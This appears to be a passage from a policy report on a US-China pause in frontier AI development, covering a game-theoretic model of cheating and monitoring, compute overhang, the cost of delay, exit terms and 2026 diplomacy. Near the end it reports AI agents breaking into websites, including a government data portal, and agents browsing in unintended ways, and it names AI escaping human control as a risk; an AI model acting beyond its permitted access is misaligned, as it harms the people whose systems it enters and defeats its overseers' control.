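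Scher and colleagues admit many other weaknesses. A member could run a secret state project, or a country that never joined could build a superintelligence. Because the agreement leaves existing chips in place, a government that openly broke it could move quickly. New methods might need far less computation. Leaders who suspected a secret project abroad might decide that racing was safer than waiting. The United States would also give up its technological lead, inspections could expose secrets, and governments could misuse the monitoring against their own people. Scher and colleagues still prefer these risks to a race, but they concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

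### Why a joint pause may have a time limit

In Gan's model, even an agreement both countries want could become too hard to keep. Both begin by freezing their most capable models and continuing safety research, so the gap between them stays the same. Then the follower secretly restarts training. The leader has to find out and restart its own training before the follower passes its frozen models. At the beginning of the pause, it has 12 months to do this.

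Gan assigns each outcome a value. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats and isn't caught in time gets 3.2, while the country that keeps pausing gets 0.6. As in the earlier game between two developers, each side is tempted to race even though both prefer a joint pause to a joint race. If the leader discovers the cheating in time, it restarts training because racing is worth more to it than waiting, and both countries get 1.0.

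Let q be the chance of timely detection. Cheating doesn't pay if

2.5 ≥ 1.0q + 3.2(1 − q)

which requires q to be at least 0.32. About a one-in-three chance of detection is therefore enough to deter a cheat.

If monitoring produces an average of m discoveries a month, at random times, the chance of at least one within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). A 32 per cent chance therefore requires mw to be at least 0.383. With 12 months to respond, m must be about 0.032, or one discovery every 31 months on average.

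Monitoring costs each country 27m, or 0.86 on the scale used for the other values. Each country gains 1.5 from a joint pause (2.5 minus 1.0), so both are willing to pay for monitoring.

The trouble is that chips keep accumulating. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, even during the pause. A follower that cheats later has more chips to cheat with and passes the frozen models sooner. The leader then has less time to respond, so the two countries need more intensive monitoring to get the same chance of detection:

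| Months into the pause | Time for the follower to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Worth paying for a gain of 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | No |

The cost of enough monitoring reaches 1.5 after 18.9 months of the pause, when the follower needs only 6.9 months to catch up. After that, both countries would rather race than pay for it, although the visible gap between their models hasn't changed since the pause began.

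Deterrence here is also weaker than it sounds. A country that cheated anyway would have a 32 per cent chance of being detected in time. Even if both countries spent the whole 1.5 on monitoring at the start, that chance would rise to only about 49 per cent. A government that feared a catastrophe would probably want much better odds than these two countries would pay for.

#### What the 18.9 months depends on

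Small changes to the assumptions make a large difference:

| Change | Last month in which the pause is worth its cost |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | The pause never starts |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and relies only on its own research | The pause never starts |
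| The leader could also cheat faster as its chips accumulate | 12.4 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |

Matched safety research helps because it makes the joint pause safer, and therefore more valuable to both sides. Equal computing power is more worrying, because an agreement becomes harder to start and to keep if Chinese companies close the gap in chips. Waiting for China to become a more equal partner could therefore be a mistake.

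The 18.9-month figure comes from an illustrative example, and Gan says there is no evidence to guide the values he gives to survival and strategic control. He also assumes that a country loses its position as soon as its rival's models surpass its own frozen ones. In his simulation, though, a leader that waited the full 36 months would still reach the most advanced level first after restarting.

The values in the game imply a much lower risk of catastrophe than the scenario used in the rest of the paper. When Gan uses the scenario's risks, the agreement works only from month 6.1 to 10.4. At first, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather stay paused than restart if the other side cheated, so its threat to restart isn't credible. Safety research during the pause eventually makes the threat credible by making a race less dangerous.

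Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the code and edit the paper. He says he checked everything it produced. Readers can check the steps above by hand, but not the catch-up times, which come from simulations.

The trend in Gan's result is more useful than the date. If models stay frozen while the follower's computing power grows, the leader has less time to respond to cheating. An agreement that also froze computing power would prevent this. The AI Futures Project has proposed a joint pause from 2035 to 2040. In Gan's model, a five-year pause would be very hard to sustain without such a freeze or much cheaper monitoring.

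### The rush after a pause and the cost of waiting

The same accumulation of chips is a problem when the pause ends, because it speeds up development. Gan models the final stretch of development, from an AI model that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Without a pause, this stretch takes 18 months. The extra chips shorten it to 11.2 months after a one-year pause and 6.5 months after a two-year pause. The two-year pause therefore delays the end of the stretch by only about a year, and people then have to cope with the same changes almost three times as fast.

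This compute overhang is a good argument against an idle pause, but it is weaker if researchers use the time well. In Gan's scenario, the worldwide chance of a catastrophe is 80 per cent in a race, 27 per cent after a one-year joint pause and 7 per cent after a two-year one, even with the faster restart. But these figures again assume that the danger ends when the first country finishes. If it doesn't, the chance of a catastrophe is still 79 per cent after a two-year pause.

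Governments could also avoid a sudden restart by raising the limit on training runs in steps, as Finke suggests. Developers would then have more chips than they could legally use for a single run. They could still run more experiments at once, so gradual limits would only reduce the rush. Limits on new chips and data centres would help more, but they would also leave less computing power for people using existing models.

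Fewer chips might accumulate than Gan assumes, because companies may buy fewer if they can't train bigger models. He admits that his model leaves this out. But customers would still want to use existing models, and a developer that expected the pause to end soon would have a strong reason to stock up on chips.

A pause would also delay the benefits of AI if its development goes well. Better AI might speed up medical research or raise incomes, and some people who are ill now would not live to benefit. Scher and colleagues accept that their proposed agreement would mean giving up useful capabilities and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. Their exceptions for medical and other specialised systems would reduce the loss, but a general model that could help in many fields would still arrive later.

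How long a delay is worth accepting depends on how much it reduces the danger. Suppose a catastrophe would destroy all the benefits of advanced AI, and each year of delay reduces their value by 3 per cent, about the discount rate Gan uses. With a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe and no delay, the expected value is 90 per cent of the maximum. A two-year delay leaves 94 per cent of the benefits, so it is worth accepting if it cuts the risk to about 4 per cent. A 20-year delay leaves only 54 per cent, so it would not be worth accepting even if it removed the risk completely.

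This is a serious problem for a halt lasting decades, which Scher and colleagues think may be necessary. Their best reply is that extinction would also prevent all future lives, and that those lives don't matter less because they come later. If future lives aren't discounted, a long delay looks much less harmful, and even a small reduction in risk can justify it. People who agree about the dangers of AI may still disagree about a pause because they value future generations differently.

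### How a pause would end

Governments will care about how they can leave an agreement before they decide to join. Their views on AI may change quickly, and a government that fears it will be unable to leave may refuse to sign, or sign and then cheat. But if leaving is too easy, the other members can't rely on the pause. Finke surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties and found that none listed specific conditions that would end the whole treaty. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied member could leave.

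A fixed end date for the pause is easy to verify, but companies could spend the pause preparing for that date, and nobody can be sure the danger will have passed by then. Governments could instead wait for a period without AI accidents. Such a period would be weak evidence about the safety of more capable models, and somebody who wanted the pause to continue could cause an accident on purpose. A council of experts might judge the danger better, but governments could disagree with it about which risks matter most. If the pause instead lasted until countries had created a joint AI project, a country whose membership was essential could prolong the pause by staying out.

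Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would have to address AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse, and severe harm to society, and the members would then have to accept them. If the members could not agree on conditions within five years, they could extend the agreement for two more years or let it end.

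The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues has no end date, and its limits stay until both the United States and China agree to relax them. A stalemate would therefore prolong the pause, whereas it would end the pause under Finke's plan. Finke's version would be easier to join, because neither country could keep the other in the pause indefinitely. But a government that wanted to resume the race would only have to reject every proposal for five years.

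They also disagree about withdrawal. Finke would let a country leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, and he wants members to be able to respond if an outsider begins building one. Scher and colleagues want 12 months' notice, and the departing country would have to hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips before it left.

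No government is likely to give up its chips just when it has decided it needs them. North Korea left the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons in 2003 and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. Scher and colleagues mention a stronger option, in which each country could permanently switch off the other's chips. This would make leaving much less attractive, but any government worried about a false alarm or a hacked switch would be afraid to join.

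### What governments have agreed so far

The United States and China have not agreed to limit training. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a communication channel for incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. China's State Council announced the same two measures but called the technology AI, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

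A channel between the two governments could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asked how either government would reassure the other if AI agents broke into its infrastructure without orders. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, pointed out that the channel's value depends on what counts as an incident and who answers at each end.

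Both countries have reason to want such a channel. OpenAI's agents had broken into websites, including an Australian government data portal. In October, security researchers reported that a group of agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent had been seeking information from a map app. Tencent admitted that some of the agents had browsed the web in unintended ways, but said it found no evidence of deliberate targeting.

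Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, wanted the dialogue to cover good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. If American and Chinese testers learned to trust each other's methods, they would find it easier to verify a pause later, but sharing advice on tests does not oblige anyone to act on the results.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That understanding covers how armed forces use AI and would not stop companies from training larger models. China's account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major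 breakthrough. At the Asia-Pacific summit the same day, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The dispute over chips makes a deeper agreement harder. Washington tightened its restrictions days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China threatened countermeasures. In Gan's model, cutting the follower's own research speed by 25 per cent lengthens its catch-up time from 12 to 13.5 months, so chip controls could give the United States slightly more time to respond to cheating. But they also give China a reason to see a proposed pause as another attempt to hold it back.

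Wider diplomacy has produced even less. Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September, the Associated Press reported, but the briefing did not commit any country to anything. The council can pass resolutions that bind every UN member, but the United States and China can each veto them. Britain has proposed a compact for the G20, a group of large economies. Even if the members adopted it, a G20 declaration would normally be a political promise without legal force. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

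Scher and colleagues propose a sequence in which an incident channel comes in the second stage and the two countries begin negotiating limits on training only in the third. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to hold talks. The same lead makes Trump reluctant to slow down, and Chan considers an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".
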